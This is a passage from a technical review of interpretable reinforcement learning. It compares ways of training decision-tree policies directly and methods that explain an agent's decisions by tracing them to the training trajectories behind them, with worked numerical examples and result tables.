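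Methods that revise their splits tend to be unstable. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that a change near the top of a tree can send many states down different paths. An online agent then behaves differently and collects different data, which also makes the next update harder.

### Computing the best tree of a given size

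OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), which Vos and Verwer introduced in 2023, searches for the best tree without trial and error. It requires a complete description of the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the probability of every next state and the reward for every action in every state. The search is done by a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which maximise a linear formula under linear constraints and require some variables to be whole numbers.

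The main variable is x(s, a), the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. If r(s, a) is the expected reward for that action, the expected return is

return = Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. In the grid-world, an agent that starts at A and moves right twice has x = 1 for the first move and x = 0.9 for the second. Only the second move earns a reward, so the sum is 0.9, the same return as before. The solver maximises this sum under three kinds of constraint:

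- The agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there, with arrivals discounted by γ.
- Each node of the tree tests one feature against one threshold, each leaf holds one action, and every state gets the action of the leaf it falls into.
- x(s, a) is zero unless the tree picks action a in state s.

The solver chooses all the splits together, so it avoids the weakness of greedy splitting. It also keeps an upper bound on the return that any tree of that size could achieve. When the best tree it has found reaches this bound, the solver has proved that no tree of that size can do better.

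Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small tasks, using trees of depth 3, which have at most eight leaves. VIPER copied an exactly optimal policy, so a weak oracle can't explain its shortfalls. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, OMDT did better on eight tasks after two hours, equally well on three and worse on two. These are some of the scores:

| Task | VIPER | OMDT, two hours |
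|---|---|---|
| Frozenlake, 4 by 4 cells | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozenlake, 12 by 12 cells | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Xor | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger catching an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Traffic lights | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In Frozenlake, the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the largest map, the optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side, and VIPER's tree uses some of its leaves to copy the policy's actions there. An agent following the tree never reaches that side, and the tree has too few leaves left to keep the agent out of the holes on the left. OMDT's tree uses its leaves for the states its agent visits.

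This waste seems to matter most when trees are very small. When Vos and Verwer allowed 16 leaves in later experiments, VIPER's tree scored 0.62 on the same map, close to the 0.64 of the network it copied.

OMDT is limited by its need for a complete MDP and by its running time, which can grow exponentially with the size of the program it solves. Tic-tac-toe, with its 2,424 states, produces more than 218,000 constraints. The solver proved its tree optimal within two hours on seven of the 13 tasks.

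Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their tool, DTPAYNT, beats OMDT by orders of magnitude. It starts from the best policy of any kind, ignoring the size limit, and uses a logic solver to check whether a tree of the allowed depth can represent it. If not, the tool divides the possible trees into smaller groups and repeats the search in each. It skips any group whose best policy, even without the size limit, is no better than the best tree found so far. *In Search of Trees* (2024) needs no formal model because it runs candidate trees in a simulator, but the simulator must be deterministic and the thresholds must come from a fixed list.

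### Making a question an action

Most reinforcement learning tasks come without a complete MDP. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) changes the task so that an ordinary neural network trained on it behaves exactly like a decision tree. The agent sees a lower and an upper bound for each feature instead of the feature itself, and it gets extra actions that compare a feature with a value.

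Suppose the angle of a pole, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is 0.23. The bounds on the angle start at 0 and 1. The agent compares the angle with 0.5 and finds it is lower, so the upper bound drops to 0.5. It can now make another comparison or push the cart, and after a push all the bounds return to 0 and 1. Since the bounds always start the same, a deterministic policy always begins with the same comparison, which is the top node of a tree. Its choices after each result are the nodes below. A short program can extract the whole tree by querying the policy network for every possible result, and the tree can then replace the network with no change in behaviour. The agent receives a small penalty for each comparison, which discourages deep trees.

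Standard training fails here because the bounds are 0 and 1 after every push, whatever the new state is, so they carry no information about how good the push was. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second Q-function that takes the true state as input and supplies the learning targets. The policy still depends only on the bounds.

The method, CUSTARD, matched VIPER on cart-pole, the first of three small test tasks. In the second, a production task where the agent makes items that require other items, the best version of CUSTARD earned the same reward as VIPER with trees of average depth 3.9 instead of about 6. The third task, a road with three lanes, was designed to show the drawback of imitating an expert. The first lane gives 10% less reward than the other two, which have potholes that subtract 5 points each. A shallow tree can't store the locations of all the potholes. CUSTARD's shallow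 trees use the first lane, while VIPER's imitate an expert that weaves between the potholes, and end up hitting them.

In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) then found that this kind of training can fail on much simpler problems. They used seven toy classification tasks, each with 16 points and two features. A tree of depth 2 solves each task perfectly, but neither CUSTARD's version of PPO nor a similar algorithm with a firmer theoretical basis found the best tree consistently.

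The policy acts on partial information because many states share the same bounds. It also has to be deterministic and have no memory, and nobody has a generally reliable way to learn such policies. The formulation itself was not at fault, since the method always found the best tree when Kohler and colleagues replaced the neural networks with exact tables. It soon settled on worse trees when a network represented the policy, and when a network represented the Q-function, some runs succeeded but many did not.

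A common failure was a tree with no tests. A test helps only if the right tests and actions follow it, and an untrained agent hasn't found those yet, so it learns to act immediately. Kohler and colleagues fixed this for classification, where the agent's answers don't affect which example comes next. The problem remained open for sequential tasks, where the agent's actions affect what comes next. All three researchers later worked on the extraction method INTERPRETER.

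### Softening a tree and hardening it afterwards

The differentiable trees that Silva and colleagues published in 2020 are soft during training, so PPO can train them directly on reward. Afterwards, a conversion step hardens the tree so that each node tests one feature, each test selects one branch and each leaf gives one action.

The loss occurs in this last step. Marton and colleagues print a soft tree for cart-pole whose top node computes

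−1.14 × position − 0.30 × velocity + 0.94 × angle + 0.11 × angular velocity + 0.99

If hardening keeps only the feature with the largest weight, the node tests the cart's position and ignores the pole's angle, whose weight is almost as large. The hardened tree follows a rule that nobody trained. In the OMDT experiments, hardened trees did no better than random actions, and Vos and Verwer left them out of the comparison. A 2022 method by Paleja and colleagues reduces the performance lost in hardening, but it puts linear formulas in the leaves, which are harder to read.

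### Policy gradients for hard trees

DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), which Vos and Verwer published in 2024, keeps the tree hard and applies the gradient to its training targets. The first tree is a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, the current tree runs for 10,000 steps, and a neural network estimates the advantage of each action taken. The algorithm then calculates new target probabilities for the actions in each state visited. If the tree gave left and right 0.5 each and left did better than average, the new targets might be 0.6 and 0.4. CART fits a new tree to these targets, and DTPO keeps it if the training objective improves. After 1,500 rounds, DTPO returns the best tree found, keeping only the most probable action in each leaf.

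CART still chooses each tree's splits greedily, but it builds a new tree every round, so no early split is permanent. This takes a lot of data, because a new tree learns what the old one did from the current batch alone. In complex tasks, a batch may need 50,000 steps.

With at most 16 leaves, VIPER had the higher average return on ten of 17 tasks and DTPO on seven. These differences largely match how well neural networks trained with DQN and PPO did on the same tasks. On a three-dimensional navigation task, the DQN that VIPER copies learned nothing, so VIPER scored 0 and DTPO 49.3. On the largest Frozenlake map, where Q-learning works well and PPO fails, VIPER scored 0.62 and DTPO 0.15. Training the tree directly removes the need for a good network to copy, but DTPO has the weaknesses of the policy gradient method it is based on, including a tendency to get stuck in local optima.

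SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, trains a hard tree with gradients. When the tree computes an action, each node tests one feature and sends the state down one branch. To compute the gradient, SYMPOL treats this hard step as if it were smooth. For example, if a node tests whether the angle is above 0.1 and the state's angle is 0.3, the logistic function of the difference, 0.2, is 0.55. The tree rounds this to 1, so the test passes. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so SYMPOL leaves it out of the gradient and uses the slope of the logistic curve, about 0.25. This is the gradient of a smoother function than the tree, so it is only a guide to which changes help. To keep training stable, SYMPOL gradually increases the number of steps it collects between updates, up to 128 times the initial number.

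Marton and colleagues measured how much reward is lost between the model that they trained and the tree that a person would read. They compared SYMPOL with hardened soft trees and with trees distilled from a PPO network by a simplified version of VIPER. In the table, the first number in each pair is the reward of the trained model and the second is the reward of the final tree:

| Method | Cart-pole | LunarLander | Pendulum |
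|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 → 500 | −9 → −57 | −305 → −323 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 500 → 476 | 256 → −150 | −169 → −854 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 500 → 446 | 256 → −197 | −169 → −1251 |
| Hardened soft tree | 500 → 128 | −91 → −221 | −295 → −1343 |

SYMPOL has no conversion step, so its small differences come from testing the same tree on new episodes. Marton and colleagues summarise the performance losses with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 count as large. Over five control tasks, d averaged −0.02 for SYMPOL, 3.1 for hardened trees, 2.5 for distilled trees of depth 8, and 3.4 for those of depth 5. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) restates these findings.

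VIPER did about as well as the simplified version, scoring 480 on cart-pole at depth 8. Its perfect score in 2018 was on an easier cart-pole task that ended after 200 steps instead of 500.

The averages depend heavily on LunarLander and Pendulum, since distillation lost little on the other tasks. Pendulum's continuous actions may explain part of the loss there, because VIPER's 16-leaf trees averaged −207 when Vos and Verwer allowed only two actions. On LunarLander, SYMPOL lost little in conversion, but its score of −57 was far from solving the task, while the network scored 241. Engelhardt and colleagues extracted an oblique tree of depth 2 that did solve it. So a tree with "no information loss" represents the agent exactly, even if the agent performs poorly.

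SYMPOL did better on grid puzzles, where a test such as "is there lava ahead?" suits a tree. On one puzzle, it scored 0.95 and the network scored 0.76. In another, the goal and the lava were always in the same places, and the agent solved the task every time. Its tree had no test for the goal, which showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, both the agent and the neural networks got stuck. After they retrained the tree with random positions, it learned to look for the goal. Someone who finds such a fault in a surrogate tree must still check that the network also has it.

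### Trees fitted to recorded data

With a fixed set of recorded trajectories, training a tree becomes ordinary supervised learning. In *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression*, Koirala and Fleming (2024) turn each recorded step into a table row, with the action as the target. Plain imitation would copy good and bad runs alike, so they add the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in that run, as an input. If a run earned rewards of 0, 2 and 3, its three rows have a return-to-go of 5, 5 and 3. To use the trained policy, a person sets a high return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward from it as it arrives. A second version weights the rows by return instead.

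*F1tenth Autonomous Racing With Offline Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2024) gives the policy for a small racing car the same three inputs: the observation, the time step and the return-to-go. Both works use boosting, which sums the outputs of many trees, so their policies are quick to train but about as hard to read as a neural network.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) tested single trees on nine datasets from three simulated robots. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, trees with a depth of at most 3 or at most 8 leaves averaged 8.0, and the next size up, with a depth of at most 5 or at most 32 leaves, averaged 10.7. With no limit on leaves and depths of up to 30, single trees averaged 63.6, and an ensemble of 1,000 trees averaged 76.8. These figures are biased upward because Polenciuc tried many starting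 values for the return-to-go and kept the best result for each random seed.

The return requested at the start could change the result greatly. One tree scored 113.5 when the requested return was 0.90 on a normalised scale and 58.6 when it was 0.85. The same tree can also choose different actions in the same state, depending on how much reward the agent has already collected. The tree still describes the policy exactly, but a reader can't follow a decision from the state alone.

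### Whether direct training works on larger tasks

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, the INTERPRETER paper, objects that iterative bounding MDPs were only tested on small toy problems. The experiments for OMDT, DTPO and SYMPOL are similarly limited, covering grid-worlds, simple games and classic control tasks. INTERPRETER's programs matched the networks they were extracted from on most of the Atari games tested, and each took only minutes to extract.

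Vos and Verwer left out tasks with image input because a test on a single pixel means little to a reader. INTERPRETER receives the coordinates of the objects on the screen instead of pixels, so a direct method could be tried on the same input. Polenciuc's results suggest that simulated robots would be harder, at least for small trees trained on recorded data.

The largest task in this group of papers comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose tool, DTPAYNT, combines direct optimisation with a tree that copies a fixed policy. For a model with 1.5 million states, an existing tool had produced a tree with 236 internal nodes. DTPAYNT reduced it to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. DTPAYNT still needs an exact model of the task, and it scales to models this large only when a small tree with good performance exists.

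## The case for explaining a decision by the training trajectories behind it

Even a decision tree that matches the agent exactly can't show what taught the agent to act that way, because it describes only the finished policy. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that an explanation should also identify the past experience behind a decision. In critical fields such as surgery, they expect people to trust a decision more if they can look at the trajectories responsible for it.

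They offer this as a complement to saliency maps, but they are more dismissive of trees, which they say fail to approximate complex policies. The short programs that Kohler and colleagues extracted from Atari agents suggest that this claim is too sweeping, but the case for training data doesn't depend on it. Someone who wants to delete a faulty recording or collect better ones needs to know which recordings matter, however accurate the tree is.

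### The smallest set that changes the action

Take a state s, a dataset D and a fixed training algorithm, and write π(D) for the policy that the algorithm learns from D. Deshmukh and colleagues want to find the smallest set of trajectories S for which

π(D without S) chooses a different action in s from π(D)

If the agent moves right after training on all the trajectories but up after training without a set S of them, and removing any smaller set would not change the move, then S explains the move to the right. Several sets may tie for smallest, and each is then an equally good explanation.

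Searching for this set directly is feasible only on very small problems. The grid-world dataset has 60 trajectories, which form 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) subsets, and each would need its own retraining. At one retraining per second, this would take about 37 billion years. Starting with the smallest subsets helps only if the answer is very small, because there are 1,770 pairs but more than five million sets of five.

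Removing one trajectory at a time takes only 60 retrainings, but it can miss the explanation. Suppose ten trajectories reach the goal through the same corridor. If any one is removed, the agent still learns to use the corridor from the other nine, so each trajectory appears to have no influence, although together they are the reason for the decision. Data Shapley values, which Cheng and colleagues describe, address this by considering every subset of trajectories, but that again requires retraining the agent on each subset.

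Even removing steps one at a time takes too long for agents that learn from a large store of single steps. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, point out that such an agent typically stores one new step per training update, so retraining once for each stored step takes a number of updates that grows with the square of the original number. They estimated that this would take more than 460 days for a simulated humanoid robot.

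### From trajectories to clusters

Deshmukh and colleagues reduce the number of retrainings by removing whole groups of similar trajectories. This also helps with the corridor problem, since the ten runs are likely to end up in the same group. Their method has five steps:

1. Turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, its embedding. A sequence encoder (an LSTM or a transformer, two kinds of neural network that read sequences) produces one list for every observation, action and reward, and the embedding is the average of these lists.
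2. Group the embeddings with X-means, a version of the k-means clustering algorithm that also chooses the number of clusters.
3. Compute one embedding for the whole dataset, and one for each version of the dataset that lacks a cluster.
4. Train a new agent on each of these reduced datasets. The resulting policies are called explanation policies.
5. Compare the explanation policies with the original policy in the state of interest, and attribute the decision to one cluster.

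Step 4 changes only the data. The algorithm, its settings and the network's initial weights stay the same. The trajectories formed ten clusters in the grid-world, eight in Seaquest (the Atari submarine game) and ten in HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot). These three main test tasks therefore needed 28 explanation policies, plus one original policy each.

Step 3 gives the method a way to judge how much of the data a removal takes away. It adds up the embeddings of all the trajectories in a dataset, divides the sum by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

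dⱼ = exp(sⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(sₖ / τ)

Here sⱼ is the j-th number in the scaled sum, dⱼ is the j-th number in the data embedding, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The order of the trajectories does not affect the data embedding. Suppose three trajectories have the embeddings (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the scaling constant is 2, and τ is 1. The scaled sum is (1, 1), and the data embedding is (0.5, 0.5). Removing one of the first two trajectories changes the data embedding to (0.38, 0.62). Removing only the third changes it to (0.73, 0.27), which is about twice as far from the original.

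The method measures this data distance with the Wasserstein metric, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between positions. A small distance is meant to indicate a small change to the data, but it could also result from removing many trajectories. Adding the same amount to every number in the list does not change the output of softmax, so removing even a large cluster would leave the data embedding unchanged if the cluster's embeddings added the same total to each position.

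### How the method chooses one cluster

In step 5, the method first keeps the clusters whose removal moved the action furthest from the original. Among these, it picks the one with the smallest data distance. This approximates the ideal of choosing the smallest set whose removal changes the decision.

For example, suppose the original agent moves right. An agent trained without cluster A also moves right, one trained without cluster B moves up, and one trained without cluster C moves down. If any two different moves count as equally far apart, B and C tie in the first stage. If the data distance is 0.010 for B and 0.004 for C, the method selects C because its distance is smaller. With continuous actions such as motor torques, exact ties should be rare, so the first stage is usually enough to determine the choice.

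As written, the procedure always selects a cluster, even if no removal changes the action. In that case, all the clusters tie at an action distance of zero, and the procedure selects the one with the smallest data distance. Users therefore need to check that removing the selected cluster changes the action.

### The grid-world results

The seven-by-seven board has walls and more than one goal cell, and every ordinary move costs 0.1. Deshmukh and colleagues collected the 60 trajectories from the runs of other agents. They scaled the data distances so that the largest is 1. In the table, the clusters are in order of data distance:

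| Cluster left out | Cells where the action changed, out of 49 | Data distance | Share of decisions attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.0005 | 50% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0026 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.0034 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.0042 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0058 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0111 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0163 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.1745 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.0000 | 0 |

Cluster 6 has the smallest data distance, so it wins every tie it is in. Cluster 3 has a distance of 0.0111, and six clusters have smaller ones, so its 37.5% share comes only from cells where removing any one of those six leaves the action unchanged.

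A cluster with a share of zero can still have had an effect. Cluster 9 consists of runs that fall into the lava. Leaving it out changes the action in seven cells, as many as for any other cluster, yet the method attributes no decision to it because its large data distance makes it lose almost any tie. The second column is therefore a better guide than the last to whether the falls taught the agent anything.

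The shares are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight decisions. The second column adds up to 40, so in at least nine of the 49 cells no single removal changes the action. The agent may have learned those decisions from several clusters, any of which would have been enough. The method can attribute each decision to only one cluster, so it cannot report this.

The main example is the agent's move to the right in cell (1, 1). Deshmukh and colleagues show three trajectories from the cluster to which the method attributes this move. Only one of them passes through (1, 1). The researchers take this as evidence that distant experience can strongly influence a decision, an influence that a search for similar past situations would miss.

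Such an influence is possible because the grid-world agent uses model-based learning, meaning it builds a model of what each move leads to and plans with it. A run that starts elsewhere and reaches a goal can supply the last part of a route that begins at (1, 1). If the agent had never seen that part, moving right might not look worthwhile.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the cluster influenced the decision than that the two distant trajectories did. Deshmukh and colleagues retrained without the whole cluster, then chose the three trajectories by how well they matched the state and action in question. They didn't test any of the three alone, so the run through (1, 1) could account for the entire change. With only 60 trajectories, they could have settled this by retraining with each of the three removed, one at a time.

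The paper also examines how the original agent rates the actions that the explanation policies prefer. The policies that disagreed most with the original agent tended to choose actions that it rates poorly, which the paper counts in the method's favour. But an agent that picks its highest-rated action must rate every alternative the same or lower, so much of this correlation follows from how the agent chooses actions.

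### What the named runs show in larger tasks

Seaquest and HalfCheetah trajectories are too long for the encoders, so Deshmukh and colleagues cut them into pieces of 30 and 25 steps respectively. Clusters of these pieces correspond roughly to behaviours. In Seaquest, they include filling up with oxygen, fighting near the surface, and bursting after a collision; in HalfCheetah, long forward strides, jumping on the hind leg, and running with the head down.

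In one Seaquest scene, the agent steers left. To explain the move, the method returns three pieces of training data in which the submarine lines up to face enemies coming from the left side of the screen. These examples suggest a purpose for the move, which a heat map of the screen might not do.

The HalfCheetah example is more striking because the action is hard to interpret: it is a set of six torques, such as 0.95 at the back thigh and −0.84 at the back foot. The pieces of training data show the robot getting up from the floor, so a viewer can describe the action in simple terms. However, the last selection step favours pieces that resemble the current situation. If the robot is on the floor, that step would probably select pieces that show it getting up, even if the decision depended mainly on other data.

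In HalfCheetah, removing the cluster of long forward strides had the largest effect. The starting state's estimated return fell from 131.5 to 83.6, and the agent's actions changed more than when any other cluster was removed. But the method attributed only 16% of decisions to that cluster, and no cluster received more than about 20%. For three of the ten clusters, removal raised the estimated return, so the agent may have been better off without them.

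Deshmukh and colleagues also tried Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The method attributed 31% of decisions to a cluster in which the player loses a life and 26% to one with shots from the right-hand corner, which help to dig a tunnel through the bricks. Both attributions make sense to someone who knows the game, but these two clusters have the smallest data distances of the eleven, so the ranking may partly reflect the tie-breaking rule.

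The Breakout figures also don't quite fit the rule. Leaving out the lost-life cluster, which has the smallest data distance, changed the action in 67% of states. If all different actions were equally far apart, this cluster should have received about 67% of the attributions rather than 31%. Either the attributed decisions were unusual, or the program treated some buttons as further apart than others.

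### TREX and agents with several objectives

Many tasks have conflicting objectives, such as running fast and saving energy. A multi-objective agent receives a separate reward for each objective and a preference such as (0.75, 0.25), which gives the first objective three times the weight of the second. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic adapted trajectory attribution to such agents to investigate which behaviours produce an agent's trade-off between objectives.

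For each preference, they run a trained expert for 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with 5% random actions for variety. They cut the runs into slightly overlapping 20-step pieces, encode them with the expert's own transformer and group them with k-means. They then train a smaller agent, which they call the original policy, on all the pieces, and one more agent for each cluster, with that cluster left out. With three preferences on each of three simulated robots, this meant training 42 agents, nine of them original policies.

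*TREX* removes runs that the expert produced after training. This shows which behaviours a copy of the expert needs to reach a similar balance. It can't show what taught the expert to act as it does, because the expert never learned from those runs.

Rajapakse and colleagues compare total returns instead of the action in a single state. For objective i, the relative loss from leaving out cluster c is

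ΔRⁱ = (Rⁱ of the original policy − Rⁱ without c) / Rⁱ of the original policy

A positive value means that the return fell. With two objectives and preference weights w₁ and w₂, the attribution score is

score = |w₁ΔR¹ − w₂ΔR²|

The score is large when the return on one objective rises and the return on the other falls. When both returns fall, the two terms partly cancel. This is deliberate, because a fall in both may only mean that the reduced dataset was too poor to learn from.

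The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah with equal weights:

| Policy | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's copy, all data | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Leaving out cluster 0 raised speed by 34% and lowered energy saving by 15%. The weighted score is 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.24. The published table gives 0.488 for this robot because it leaves out the weights. Rajapakse and colleagues watched the pieces in cluster 0 and saw small, slow hops, which fits the result that a copy trained without them runs faster. Leaving out cluster 2, which contains long, fast strides, had the opposite effect. Cluster 1 fits less well, because it also appeared to contain long, fast strides but the robot ran faster without it.

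In a task with a four-legged robot, the two objectives are distance along two axes. When the second axis had three quarters of the weight, leaving out a cluster of trajectory pieces in which the robot moved quickly along that axis cut the distance along it by 61%. Leaving out another cluster, in which the robot stood still, changed both returns by less than 1%. The second result is a useful check, since data without movement should have little effect on how far the robot learns to travel.

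Leaving out a third cluster, with equal weights, reduced both distances by 13% to 14%. In the videos, the robot was moving diagonally at high speed, which helps with both objectives. Although this behaviour clearly mattered, the score was only 0.004 because it measures influence on the trade-off. A user therefore also needs the losses for the separate objectives.

The copies are a weak point because their returns differ from the expert's. With equal weights, the original policy's speed return was 10% below the expert's on HalfCheetah and 23% below on a swimming robot. On the swimmer with a preference for saving energy, it was 36% above. Several of the effects that Rajapakse and colleagues attribute to clusters are smaller than these gaps, and the tables list a single return for each policy, with no measure of how much it varies across repeated training. The largest effects, such as a 68%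 loss of speed on the swimmer after one removal, are more convincing.

### Behaviours instead of whole trajectories

Rishav and colleagues object that a long trajectory often contains several behaviours, so citing all of it explains a decision only vaguely. In a Seaquest run, the submarine may move down, fire at enemies and then refill its oxygen, and only one of these may be relevant to the decision. The objection applies less to Deshmukh and colleagues' method in Seaquest and HalfCheetah, because they had already split those runs into short pieces. But the pieces are all the same length, regardless of where one behaviour ends and the next begins.

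Rishav and colleagues learn the boundaries between behaviours from the data. An encoder assigns one of a limited set of codes to each moment of a run, and a clustering algorithm groups the codes by similarity and by how often one follows another. Each group counts as a behaviour, and a run changes behaviour whenever its code moves to another group. In a grid-world with lava and two goals, they found 12 groups, including crossing the lava, getting stuck at a wall and approaching a goal. Several groups contained only different kinds of exploration, because the recorded agents were partly trained.

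They then train a small imitation model on each behaviour. To explain an action, they compare it with what each model would do in the same state and name the behaviour whose model comes closest. This takes little compute because the agent never needs retraining. But it omits the test that makes trajectory attribution an explanation of learning, which is to retrain the agent without some of the data and see whether its action changes. "Filling oxygen" is a reasonable description of an action that resembles that behaviour, but the agent might have acted the same way without the data for it.

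### Searching by exact replay

A later method comes much closer to the ideal of the smallest set. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a driving agent in CARLA, a driving simulator, using ordinary Q-learning with a table of Q-values, and logged every update. They can replay the log from the same initial table, leaving out certain updates, and get the exact table that results. A replay needs no new driving, so they can try many candidate sets for one decision.

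The analysis covers only bad experiences, meaning updates that involve an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. To separate the effect of an experience from that of its penalty, one kind of replay skips the update and another keeps it but removes the penalty from the reward. On the full route, with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, the agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. It reached the goal from none after replays that removed either the bad experiences of the last training stage or only their penalties.

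The bad experiences make up about 22% of the updates in that stage. Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates as a control, so part of the effect may come from the amount removed.

Their explanations of single decisions involve removing far less experience. They took 47 decisions from shortly before one of the altered agents failed and asked why the full agent would have acted differently. In 46 cases, removing a small group of bad experiences, or only the penalties in them, made the full agent choose the failing agent's action. In 25 of the 47, one experience was enough.

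In one case, the full agent brakes and steers left, while the altered agent accelerates straight ahead and leaves the road. The explanation is a single update from training episode 435, when driving straight from that state took the car off the road. The table shows the Q-value of braking left minus that of accelerating straight:

| Replay | Difference | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 6.14 | Brake left |
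| Same log, without the penalty for episode 435 | 0.48 | Brake left |
| Same log, without the update from episode 435 | −1.49 | Accelerate straight |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the difference. The rest of the experience, including the episode ending there, accounts for another 1.97 and determines the choice between the actions. Removing a whole trajectory and retraining could not separate the two effects.

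Irfan and colleagues also tested whether removing other experiences would change the decision. Removing the same number of bad experiences at random from elsewhere never did. Removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases that had such experiences. The researchers then let the full agent take over at the explained decision in nine failing runs. It reached the goal in three of them with its normal table and in none without the explaining experiences.

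This result depends on several conditions. The group is the smallest only among the candidates searched, which come from the state in question and the states that the two actions lead to. Many of the agent's choices on the full route are near-ties, with a median difference of 0.009 between the best two actions, so small edits can easily reverse them. The replay keeps all other experience fixed, whereas online retraining would not. An exact replay of this kind works only with a table of Q-values.

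### Avoiding retraining in neural networks

For neural networks, Hiraoka and colleagues use a single training run to estimate the effect of removing a stored step. They give each step its own random mask, which switches off about half of the network's parameters whenever the agent trains on that step. The switched-off half should therefore learn little from the step. To estimate the step's influence, they compare the performance of that half alone with that of the full network. For the humanoid robot, this took about one day, compared with an estimated 460 days for retraining.

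They tested the estimates by checking whether they showed each step helping the agent to fit that same step, as it should. For the Q-function, the estimate had the right sign for more than 90% of steps on all four robots. For the policy, the figure ranged from above 70% to above 90%. This is a fairly easy test, and it doesn't show that the method can find the experience behind a particular decision.

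Harder tests have produced less encouraging results for estimates that take little compute. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a language model during online reinforcement learning and tried to trace it to the training steps that produced it. On two of three training runs, ranking the steps by gradient size did at least as well as the best method that looked for the behaviour itself.

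## How far the trajectory explanation depends on an LSTM or transformer encoder

Deshmukh and colleagues remove clusters of trajectories, which they form from the output of a neural network, the sequence encoder. In the grid-world, the method tests ten of the roughly 10¹⁸ possible subsets of the data, and the encoder largely determines which ten. The explanation of the policy network therefore depends partly on a second network that is also unreadable.

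### How the three encoders read a trajectory

Deshmukh and colleagues used a different encoder for each of their three main tasks. All three learned to predict parts of a trajectory from what came before, not to group behaviours. The hope is that a network has to keep track of what the agent is doing to predict well.

For the grid-world, they trained an LSTM. It reads one element of the sequence at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, forward to the next. Each number in the memory changes by the same rule:

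new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

An LSTM computes its new memory by multiplying the old memory by one gate, multiplying a candidate value by a second gate, and adding the results. It calculates the gates, which lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate from the current element and its own previous output. If the old memory is 0.8, the gates are 0.9 and 0.5, and the candidate is 0.4, the new memory is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92. A third gate controls how much of the memory goes into the output for that element. The LSTM was trained with the trajectory transformer's procedure, replacing the transformer.

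*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the trajectory transformer, which Deshmukh and colleagues used for HalfCheetah. It sorts the values of each state or action dimension into bins and treats each dimension as a separate token, the unit that a transformer reads. For example, 100 equal bins for a joint angle between −1 and 1 would each cover 0.02. With N state dimensions, M action dimensions and one reward per step, a run of T steps becomes T(N + M + 1) tokens. The network learns to predict every token from the earlier ones, so it has to model how the robot's body responds as well as how the agent acts.

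For Seaquest, the encoder was a decision transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Decision Transformer* (2021). It represents each step as three tokens: the return-to-go (the total reward still to come), the state and the action. A whole screen image therefore becomes one token. The network learns to predict only the actions, because Chen and colleagues found that also predicting states or returns did not improve performance. In their tests it scored 2.5 on Seaquest, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100. That was better than the other methods they compared, and a network that plays poorly may still be able to tell behaviours apart. But the score is not strong evidence that the network has learned how the game works.

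Both transformers combine tokens by attention. The network computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token, and the output for token i is

zᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where the weights wᵢⱼ are the softmax of the products qᵢ · kⱼ

The sum runs over token i and the tokens before it, so later tokens have no effect on earlier outputs. With two tokens and products of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

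### Averaging the outputs

An encoder produces one vector for every token, but clustering needs one vector for every trajectory. Deshmukh and colleagues take the mean, a common way to turn word vectors into a sentence vector:

t = [e(o₁) + e(a₁) + e(r₁) + … + e(o_T) + e(a_T) + e(r_T)] / 3T

Here e(o₁) is the output vector for the first observation, e(a₁) for the first action, e(r₁) for the first reward, and so on. Suppose a run has two steps, with outputs (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) for the first and (3, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 5) for the second. The six vectors add up to (6, 12), and dividing by six gives the embedding (1, 2).

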